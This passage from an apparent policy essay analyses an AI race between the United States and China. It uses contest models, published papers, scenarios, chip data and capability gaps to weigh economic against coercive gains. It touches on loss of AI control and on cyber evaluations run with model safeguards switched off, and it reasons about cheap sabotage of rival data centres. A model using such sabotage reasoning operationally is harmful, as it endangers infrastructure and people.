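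MAIM would also leave much of the positional prize intact. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run consumer services, so the leader could still grow rich by selling AI. A government could extend the doctrine to any project that threatened its share of world output, but it would then be threatening ordinary commerce and creating many more occasions for war.

### A contest with a smaller prize

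A simple contest model shows how much defence might slow a race. Suppose two equally capable countries each decide how much to spend on winning, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Let *G* be how much more a country gets from winning than from losing.

If both countries spend *e*, each has a 50% chance. A country that spends one more unit raises its chance by about 1/(4*e*), which is worth *G*/(4*e*) to it. It keeps adding until that extra unit is worth only the one unit it costs, so

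*e* = *G* / 4

In this version, both countries receive the absolute gains whoever wins, so *G* includes only the positional payoff *P* and the part of the coercive payoff *C* that defences do not block. The table uses the earlier figures for the two kinds of lead.

| | Mostly coercive prize | Mostly positional prize |
|---|---|---|
| *P* and *C* | 20 and 60 | 50 and 10 |
| *G* with no defences | 80 | 60 |
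| Each country's spending | 20 | 15 |
| *G* if defences block 80% of *C* | 32 | 52 |
| Each country's spending | 8 | 13 |

Good defences reduce spending by 60% when the prize is mostly coercive and by only 13% when it is mostly positional.

The calculation assumes that there is a single winner, that neither side gets its money back, that both care only about the average result, and that both defend themselves equally well. If only one country defends itself in the mostly coercive case, the undefended country can gain just 32 by winning, while the defended one can still gain 80. By the same kind of calculation, the defended country then spends about 16 and the other about seven. Total spending falls from 40 to 23, but the defended country now has a 71% chance of winning, and its competitor might reasonably wonder whether it was preparing to attack.

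The calculation may also understate what defence can do, because it leaves out the harm to the loser. Suppose the winner of the mostly positional contest could extract a concession worth 10 by threatening blackouts and other damage that would cost the loser 100. If each country expects to suffer the damage if it loses, *G* is 160 and each spends 40. Defences that block 80% of both the concession and the damage reduce *G* to 72 and each country's spending to 18. Fear of damage can therefore drive a race even when coercion would gain the winner little, and defences are good at reducing that fear.

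But defence may itself affect a country's relative wealth. Jackson thinks modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive ones. If so, two countries might also compete over resilience, though that race would be much less dangerous.

### What published models count as the prize

The contest leaves out the danger that racing creates for everyone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include it. In their model, two countries choose between a careful pace and a fast one that neglects safety. If either chooses the fast pace, both bear a shared cost *k*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of reaching AGI first, but a careful country facing a fast one has a smaller chance, *x*. Racing is then the better choice, whatever the other country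 does, if

(0.5 − *x*) × *G* > *k*

Suppose *x* is 0.3 and *k* is 10. With no defences, the left side is 16 for the mostly coercive prize and 12 for the mostly positional one, so both countries race for either prize. Good defences reduce these figures to 6.4 and 10.4. A country competing for the mostly coercive prize would now prefer to be careful as long as the other was too, but a country competing for the mostly positional prize would still do better by racing.

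Even a low enough *G* does not guarantee restraint, because in this model a country that expects the other to race always does better by racing too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways of verifying what the other side is doing. They also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. In that version, restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than racing in the meantime, so ordinary commercial returns can matter as much as the final prize.

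Abraham and colleagues' prize combines access to markets, influence over standards, geopolitical leverage and military advantage, so their general result doesn't depend on which of these is largest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses one number for the winner's advantage, which reflects how hostile the countries are, how much of the benefit spills over to the loser, and how quickly winning produces military power. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A smaller advantage lowers how bad the countries must consider that catastrophe to be for a mutual pause to be stable. Either defences or sharing the benefits could reduce the advantage. The paper also finds that racing is most tempting when the two countries are almost level, as some measures suggest the United States and China are.

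Other models do depend on a coercive prize. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way around nuclear deterrence. They argue that anyone who believes this should be reluctant to race, because the other side would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, and because a system strong enough to defeat a superpower would be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. They call the result a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to.

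If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, Katzke and Futerman would not expect the first developer to gain a decisive military advantage. Their argument would then no longer give a reason to race, or a reason to think that a race was likely to cause a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that without a decisive strategic advantage there would be no race in their sense, because a race needs a finish line and "there is no GDP race". Losing would also be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate everyone else and the others might catch up. This describes ordinary growth well, but it fits a self-reinforcing economic lead less well. If a country believed its competitor would soon be too far ahead to catch, that point would be a kind of finish line, even if nobody could say exactly where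 it was.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, 2026) starts with an economic prize. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China would enjoy the most growth if they cooperated, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. Shared dangers such as misuse and proliferation could make cooperation possible.

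If defences made wonder weapons useless, Root's two countries would return to the original game, where they still sabotage each other. But sabotage is an attack, so defences that made it fail could change that game too. In Root's model, protecting data centres could therefore help even when the countries are competing only for growth.

### Why a safe country might still strike

A rival that nobody can successfully attack may still expect to decline, and political scientists have long treated such expectations as dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it brings, as a cause of war.

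Robert Powell explained how a shift in power can lead two well-informed states to fight. The rising state can't make a binding promise to treat the declining one well later, so the declining state may prefer to fight before it weakens further.

Suppose two countries divide 100 points of benefits every year for 10 years. If the declining country fights now, each side can expect 40 a year after the costs of war, or 400 in total. If it waits, it will be so weak from the second year on that it gets only 10 a year. Even if the rising country gave it all 100 points in the first year, the declining country would end up with only 190. Both would be better off if the declining country got 45 a year and the rising country got 55, but the rising country would have no reason to keep to that deal once it was stronger.

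Defences help if the weaker country would decline because of extortion. If they let it keep 35 a year, waiting is worth up to 415 and the country has no reason to fight. Defences help much less if it would lose its share because sales fall and scientists leave.

War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that a rival would usually prefer even a steep decline. Sabotage is more tempting because it can cost very little. Suppose a cyberattack on the leader's main training run has a 5% chance of working, success is worth 100 to the rival, and the attempt costs 2. The rival can expect a net gain of 3, so the leader's defences don't deter it even though they stop 95% of attempts. As Mueller notes, denial works only if attacking costs something.

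Threatening to retaliate in kind may not work either. A rival losing the AI race might gladly give up its own weaker AI projects to destroy the leader's better ones. The leader could threaten something worse, but a threat of major retaliation for minor sabotage would be hard to believe.

Mueller argues that what governments believe about AGI matters more for stability than how fast it is approaching. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and the attack was disastrous for Japan. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree sharply about who is ahead.

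RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which describes a policy exercise in which China might reach AGI first, gives some evidence that these beliefs affect decisions. How seriously participants considered responses that could endanger stability depended on what they thought a first mover would gain. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured action against China's AI progress. The exercise can't show what a president would do, but its results are consistent with Mueller's advice that a leader should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for the country's military power. That advice may be hard to follow, because AI companies are much more vocal than the government on this subject and have an incentive to impress investors.

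A good reply to the worry about preventive attacks is that a secure state has less reason to gamble. If Fearon is right that even a much richer country can't safely invade a nuclear-armed one, a well-prepared nuclear power can wait and try to catch up. Mueller suggests that China might even prefer to let the Americans go first, then copy their work and put it to better use. China would then want to spy on American projects and would have little reason to destroy them.

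The Soviet Union in its last years is probably the closest precedent. It was falling further behind the West economically, but its nuclear forces were secure, and its leaders chose reform and withdrawal over an attack. Other leaders might have chosen differently, and an AI-driven decline could be much faster. Still, security probably removes most of the reason for a preventive war. It does less to discourage cheap sabotage, so the AI leader's data centres need protection too.

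### Making second place worth more

Another way to calm a race is to improve what the loser gets. In the contest above, both countries receive the absolute gains, such as new medicines and cheap energy, but the winner could keep these for itself. If the loser got none of the absolute gain of 40 in the mostly positional case, winning would be worth 100 more than losing, and each country would spend 25 on the race. Good defences would reduce that spending only to 23, while a believable promise to share the absolute gains would reduce it to 15.

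The winner could also hand over some of its positional gain. Each point it hands over lowers *G* by two, because the winner loses a point and the loser gains one. If both countries have good defences and the winner gives up 5 of its 50 points, *G* falls from 52 to 42. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, racing would then add 8.4 to a country's expected payoff, which is less than the shared cost of 10, so both could prefer to be careful. The winner can't share its rank this way, but it could share credit by working with the other country's scientists.

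The options Mueller lists include joint AI development and technology exchange between American and Chinese companies. Some of these would make the loser more dangerous as well as richer, since a model that helps its engineers might also help its hackers. Medicines are much easier to share, because a cancer drug gives the country that receives it no new way to attack the country that invented it.

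The promise to share is harder to make believable, because a leader that has just won the race may decide it no longer needs to share anything. Mueller expects rewards to work best when they continue over time and depend on the other side's good behaviour. But a benefit the leader can stop is also a means of pressure. After the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, a rival would have reason to doubt an offer of only access to American servers. Published model weights would be more reassuring because nobody can take them back, but for the same reason the leader could not use them to reward good behaviour.

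### Limits on the most capable models

Countries or companies could instead agree to limit how far anyone gets ahead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity, measured after the first stage of a model's training, shows how well the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a lower score is better. Under his proposal, laboratories would not pass the first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

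OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then called on 30 November for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They were mainly worried about control, and wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

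Anthropic replied on 4 December. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises the objections of Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. He argues that nobody can compare perplexity scores, because each laboratory measures them on its own private code. He also argues that limiting the first stage of training would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which score almost the same on the proposed measure but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because o1 improved so much in later training.

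Kaplan's example is a serious problem for this measure, though a better measure might avoid it. Checking that companies keep to the limits is a separate problem. The OpenAI essays name no outside body to do this, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside laboratories. A company that stops alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September at a "real competitive cost".

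A limit on AI capability that both countries respected would reduce the positional prize in a way that defences can't. If the leader had to stop at the limit, a rival seven months behind could catch up seven months later. The limit could also prevent an intelligence explosion, which occurred in nearly all of Sytsma's simulated cases of an extreme gap in wealth. But a leader with several times as many chips could still run many more copies of an equally good model. To limit that advantage, the countries would also have to agree on computing power or on how to share its benefits. And if only American laboratories accepted the limit, Chinese ones could overtake them.

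An agreement between governments would also need verification. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike and are used almost everywhere, so inspectors would have to see so much that they might learn commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they have in mind a project to build superintelligence, which they expect to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

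If they are right, countries could verify a ban on a project aimed at military dominance more easily than a limit on AI that makes an economy grow. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to run on separate hardware. That might help two governments limit their weapons, but the leader could keep using civilian AI to get richer.

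## Which kind of gain weighs more in the plausible scenarios?

The answer depends on whether we compare what the leader would gain, what the rival fears losing, or what makes governments act. Suppose a leader would gain 50 from a larger share of the world economy and 10 from making threats. Its positional payoff is five times its coercive payoff. The rival expects to lose 30 as sales fall and scientists leave, and sees a 2% chance of an attack in which it would lose 2,000. Its expected loss from attack is 40, so it has more to fear from attack than from relative decline, even though the leader would gain little by attacking. If better defences cut the damage by 80%, the expected loss from attack would fall to 8, and the rival would have more to fear from relative decline.

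Governments don't have such numbers, so their policies depend on what they believe. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, quotes the US National Security Strategy's prediction that AI "will decide the future of military power". But Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, speaking as the White House's AI adviser, as saying the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used American AI technology. Both military and commercial motives seem to drive American policy. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That suggests Beijing gives more weight to economic position, at least for now.

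### Oil or nuclear weapons

Leicht compares two ideas of winning the AI race, one like building nuclear weapons and the other like securing oil. If AI is mainly useful for war, the leader has good reason to lock its best models away, even from friendly countries that might leak them. If AI is mainly useful for growth, a lead is worth little until businesses use the models, so the leader will want to sell them widely.

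How a leader treats its best models is therefore a clue to which gains it expects. The American evidence from 2026 is mixed. American companies sell advanced models around the world, but in June the government abruptly cut off foreign access to two of them. Leicht also describes a middle course in which a great power trades access to AI for loyalty. The gain is positional if partners join because the offer is good, and coercive if they stay because they fear losing access.

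Lonergan and Jensen give more weight to economic gains. They argue that a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, which nuclear deterrence makes unlikely. They expect AI to transform economic power in particular, so they want the United States to invest at home and avoid military commitments abroad. The same advice applies at least as well to a rival with secure nuclear forces. Their argument is less convincing for attacks too small to provoke a nuclear reply, and it does not settle whether a large enough economic gap could itself threaten security.

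An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view, arguing that the first country to reach AGI would keep its monopoly almost forever and its rival would lose its sovereignty. Each government would then rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. If this is right, the coercive gain outweighs all others. But the argument depends on the monopoly lasting. A rival that gets comparable AI seven months later has probably lost some sales and some security, but not its sovereignty.

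### A lead of months that keeps eroding

In this scenario the leader releases a better model every few months, and the rival soon matches each one through distillation, theft or independent discovery. The leader stays ahead but keeps each advantage only briefly.

The leader's companies can charge more while they have the best model, and some customers will stay after competitors catch up. The leader's scientists get the credit for being first. These gains are positional, and they are small unless economies are growing very quickly.

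The main coercive gain is a temporary supply of software flaws that only the leader's models can find. If the rival repairs half of the remaining flaws every two months, only an eighth of the original flaws will still work after six months. That might tempt the leader to attack early, but the rival also only has to hold out for a few months at a time. Defences could therefore block most of the coercive gain, provided the rival can keep copying the leader's models.

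### Gradual and uneven progress

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive at different times in different fields. In biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions, even a hugely intelligent AI might bring limited gains, because so much depends on chance and interacting causes. Where AI does help, people still have to test the discovery or manufacture the product, which can take years. Mazarr also thinks developers will need new training methods, which would make progress even more uneven. There would then be no single moment when one country could dominate the other.

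The United States and China could lead in different fields. If the United States has better programming models and China has more robots, each makes positional gains that partly offset the other's. The coercive gains would be specific and usually short-lived, and a well-prepared rival could block most of them.

Mazarr expects few deliberate attacks with AI to come from other great powers. Most would come from dangerous individuals or groups, and some harm would come from AI that escapes control. Defences against these dangers can save many lives without reducing the leader's payoff, since the leader gains nothing when criminals attack the rival's hospitals. Defence can therefore be worth the money even if it denies the leader little of what its lead is worth.

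This judgement assumes that progress has no sharp threshold in any field that matters for war. Uneven progress could be dangerous if hacking is among the fastest-moving fields. Mazarr also accepts that governments might act rashly if they believed a decisive moment was coming, even if it wasn't.

### A lasting economic lead without an intelligence explosion

Here the leader spends its income from AI on more chips and data centres, which earn it more income. In Sytsma's simulations this loop rarely produced an extreme gap without an intelligence explosion, so a leader that ends up somewhat richer is more plausible than one that ends up 100 times as rich.

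Nearly all of the payoff is positional, so the rival's defences can do little to reduce it. The leader could eventually buy more weapons with its extra wealth, but the rival can afford to keep up until the leader is many times as rich.

The lead lasts only if the rival can't get enough hardware or copy what it needs. This is a demanding assumption because, as Leicht's argument suggests, the leader has to spread its AI through its own economy, and preferably those of its allies, to profit from an economic lead, and this gives others more chances to learn from it. A lasting lead probably needs something that customers can't copy by using the product, such as control over the supply of chips.

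### An intelligence explosion on one side

If only one country had an intelligence explosion, its gains in coercive power and wealth could both be enormous, but they would probably not arrive together. Software would improve first, so the leader would have better hackers and weapon designers before it had many new factories. If its industrial equipment doubled every year, the leader would have only 41% more of it after six months, while its software might be years ahead of the rival's. Its best chance to coerce the rival could therefore come before most of the economic gains.

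A disarming strike would remain difficult, and manual controls and hidden missile launchers would still be useful because they don't depend on comparable AI. The rival's ordinary computer systems and its politics would be much more exposed.

The Lowy Institute article fits this scenario better than any other. Even here, a permanent monopoly would require the leader to stop everyone else from reaching the same level later. The leader would also have to keep control of its own AI, or neither payoff would be worth much to it.

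### A sudden weapon with no ready defence

A country might discover one capability that nobody has prepared for, such as a way to disable every mobile network that uses a common type of equipment. Mitre's "wonder weapon" is an example. Finding one doesn't require a general lead in AI, so a country that was behind in most fields might do it first.

The payoff is almost entirely coercive, because the weapon is useful only for harming or threatening someone. But threats may be hard to make, because demonstrating the weapon to make them believable may show the rival what to repair, and the rival has no reason to give in if the weapon is kept secret. The weapon may therefore be better suited to one surprise attack than to repeated blackmail.

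Specific defences would at first block very little. General preparations such as spare equipment and practised recovery would still limit the damage, and the rival might block most of the harm once it understood the weapon. The leader's gain depends mainly on how long the rival takes to reach that understanding, and on whether the weapon works the first time anyone uses it.

### The scenarios compared

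The table gives rough judgements for a well-prepared rival with nuclear weapons, such as China. Nobody has measured these percentages. The coercive share already allows for the leader's fear of nuclear retaliation. The reach is the coercive share multiplied by the fraction of it that defences block.

| Scenario | Mechanism | Coercive share of payoff | Part that defences block | Reach of defensive denial | Main assumption |
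|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eroding lead of months | The rival keeps copying each advance | 30% | 70% | 21% | Copying stays possible |
| Gradual, uneven progress | Each side leads in different fields | 20% | 80% | 16% | No sharp threshold in a military field |
| Lasting economic lead | Income buys hardware, which earns more income | 10% | 80% | 8% | The rival can't get enough hardware |
| One-sided intelligence explosion | AI improves AI in one country | 50% | 30% | 15% | The leader controls its AI and others can't copy it in time |
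| Sudden weapon | One capability arrives before any defence | 80% | 10% at first, 80% later | 8% at first, 64% later | The weapon works and the rival is slow to adapt |

The reach of a rival's defences is low against a lasting economic lead because there is little coercion to block. It is equally low when a sudden weapon first appears, but because the defences don't yet work, even though there is a lot of coercion to block. More preparation can raise the reach a great deal against a sudden weapon, but hardly at all against an economic lead.

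The positional payoff is larger in the first three scenarios, which also seem the most likely. But the less likely scenarios could matter more. Suppose each of the first three has a 30% chance and is worth 100 to the leader, while an intelligence explosion and a sudden weapon each have a 5% chance and a value of 2,000. The expected value of leading is then 290, of which 148, or 51%, is coercive. In the first three scenarios alone, the coercive share averages 20%.

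Much of the disagreement about AI leads is over the value of the two extreme scenarios, set here at 2,000. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence limits what even an overwhelming leader can gain might put it at 400, which would reduce the coercive part of the expected value to 34%. Someone who expects the loser to be conquered in those scenarios would use a much higher figure and conclude that coercion matters most even if conquest is unlikely.

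### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models between two and eight months behind American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one kind of coding test. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had fallen from 15% earlier in the year to about 3%. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, and Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese research academy, who still saw weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use.

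Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking, which matters more for coercion. In tests for UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code, and Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

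The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results are a better guide to what a government with full access could do than to what an ordinary customer could do. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the results show the models' relative skill more reliably than the damage they could cause. Still, a rival that is nearly level on general tests can apparently be well behind in the skill that matters most for attacking a power grid. The gap in hacking may not be permanent, since Kimi K3 did better than the previous month's best open model. According to The Decoder, the British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

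These comparisons cover released models. Anthropic used an internal model to find its 3-SAT algorithm, so the gap between the best private models could be larger or smaller than the published figures.

The gap may also start to widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model. One source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. On 19 November a new American rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. But Z.AI released a smaller model in November and says a new design lets it match models about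 three to four times its size. If so, engineering can make up for some of the missing chips.

### Who has the chips

The gap between the United States and China is far larger in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power in AI chips since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

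China can't easily close this gap with its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in 10 times as much of the necessary memory as China would produce for it in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling has mattered more for finished chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, although the true share could be less than half or more than twice that estimate.

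RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that this advantage in computing power would matter more for economic transformation than small differences between models. That is plausible, because a company needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. Some of the economic gain already shows in revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

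China leads in other areas. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, puts it ahead in research publications as well as robots.

### What AI has done to output so far

AI had made only a small measurable difference to the American economy by late 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had followed its earlier trend. He found that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market.

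The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Spending on data centres had risen above its trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of this went to imports. The calculation also leaves out any gain from using AI to work more productively. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

Other researchers also find little effect on productivity so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and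 machines harder, and which grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

In July Furman told Feng Difan (2026) of the Chinese outlet Yicai that American labour productivity growth might rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point a year for a decade would raise the leader's share of world output from 25% to about 27% if nobody else benefited. If the rival got the same boost seven months later, its output relative to the leader's would end up only about 0.6% lower than it would otherwise have been.

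### What these figures can and can't test

The narrow gap between models fits the scenario of an eroding lead of months, and the differences between models, robots and hacking skill fit Mazarr's scenario of uneven progress. The two are compatible, and together they probably describe late 2026 best. In both, the leader's gains are mostly positional, but they aren't large.

The concentration of chips meets one of the conditions for a lasting economic lead. AI's effect on output is still too small for us to tell whether such a lead has begun. If a leader gains mostly from selling chips and renting out computing power, its share of the profits could also shrink as competitors enter the market.

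An intelligence explosion would probably appear as a rapidly widening gap, at least in the leader's private models. The public figures showed a narrowing gap for most of 2026, which is weak evidence that no explosion had begun. We can infer very little from it about whether one will begin next year. The figures can't show whether a sudden weapon exists, because a government that had one would try to hide it, and general benchmarks wouldn't reveal it.

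### Allies and small states

An ally of the leader has less reason to fear invasion than a nuclear-armed rival does, but it often depends on the leader much more. Most of what the leader could gain by coercing an ally would come from threats to cut off models or chips, as America's allies discovered in June 2026. Substitutes can deny the leader a good part of that gain. The ally also shares more of the absolute gains than a rival does, because it can usually buy the leader's technology. It might therefore be richer with a strong leader than without one, even as its share of world output falls.

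What an ally needs depends on which of Leicht's readings is right. If great powers treat AI mainly as a weapon, an ally has to choose a protector, secure its data centres and show that it won't leak technology. If they treat AI mainly as a product, an ally only needs something to sell, such as useful data or minerals, so that it can afford chips and access to models. The hardest case for an ally is if the United States restricts its best AI while China offers cheaper, slightly worse AI to everyone. An ally that chose the Chinese AI could regret it if the restricted American models later became essential for its security.

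Being an ally does not fully protect a country either. Lonergan and Jensen note that overseas raids and threats of land grabs marked the first year of President Trump's second term. Trump demanded Greenland, for example, which is a territory of Denmark, a NATO ally.

A small state with no nuclear weapons or strong protector could lose far more from coercion than the leader would gain. Suppose the leader wants a port worth 5 to it, and the state's people would lose 500 if the leader took it. The positional gain from outgrowing such a state is negligible because its economy is tiny beside the leader's. The coercive payoff therefore exceeds the positional gain in almost every scenario, and a weaker AI lead is enough to endanger the state, whose best protection may be that the leader doesn't want anything it has.

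Small states can lose position too. Leicht thinks low-income countries will have particularly little leverage, and that AI may disrupt the skilled digital work that some of them have been moving into. If a call centre closes because customers prefer the leader's AI, stronger defences would not have saved it, because nobody attacked it.

### When the leader is hostile

The judgements so far assume a leader that attacks only when it expects to profit. In the earlier example, where the coercive payoff is 60 and an attack costs 15, defences that block 80% of the payoff leave the leader with 12, so it doesn't attack. Now suppose the leader also values weakening the rival at 20. If the defences block 80% of the combined 80, the leader is left with 16, and the attack becomes worthwhile. The rival therefore needs better defences to deter a hostile leader than to deter one that only wants to profit.

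Hostility also affects how a leader uses its wealth. A friendly leader that becomes twice as rich may simply live better, while a hostile one can spend the money on weapons or use it to persuade other countries to stop trading with the rival. Powell's argument about relative gains then applies fully, because the rival has to treat much of the positional payoff as a future coercive one. In the scenario of a lasting economic lead, this could raise the coercive share well above 10% over a few decades.

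A hostile leader might also withhold medicines and other discoveries that would have helped everyone. The rival would then lose absolute gains it could have expected from a friendlier leader, and its defences could not recover them.

The rival can't be sure which kind of leader it faces. Trade and cooperation are some evidence of good intentions, but an election or a coup can change a government's aims much faster than another country can rebuild its power grid. A rival that waits for clear signs of hostility before preparing may not have enough time.
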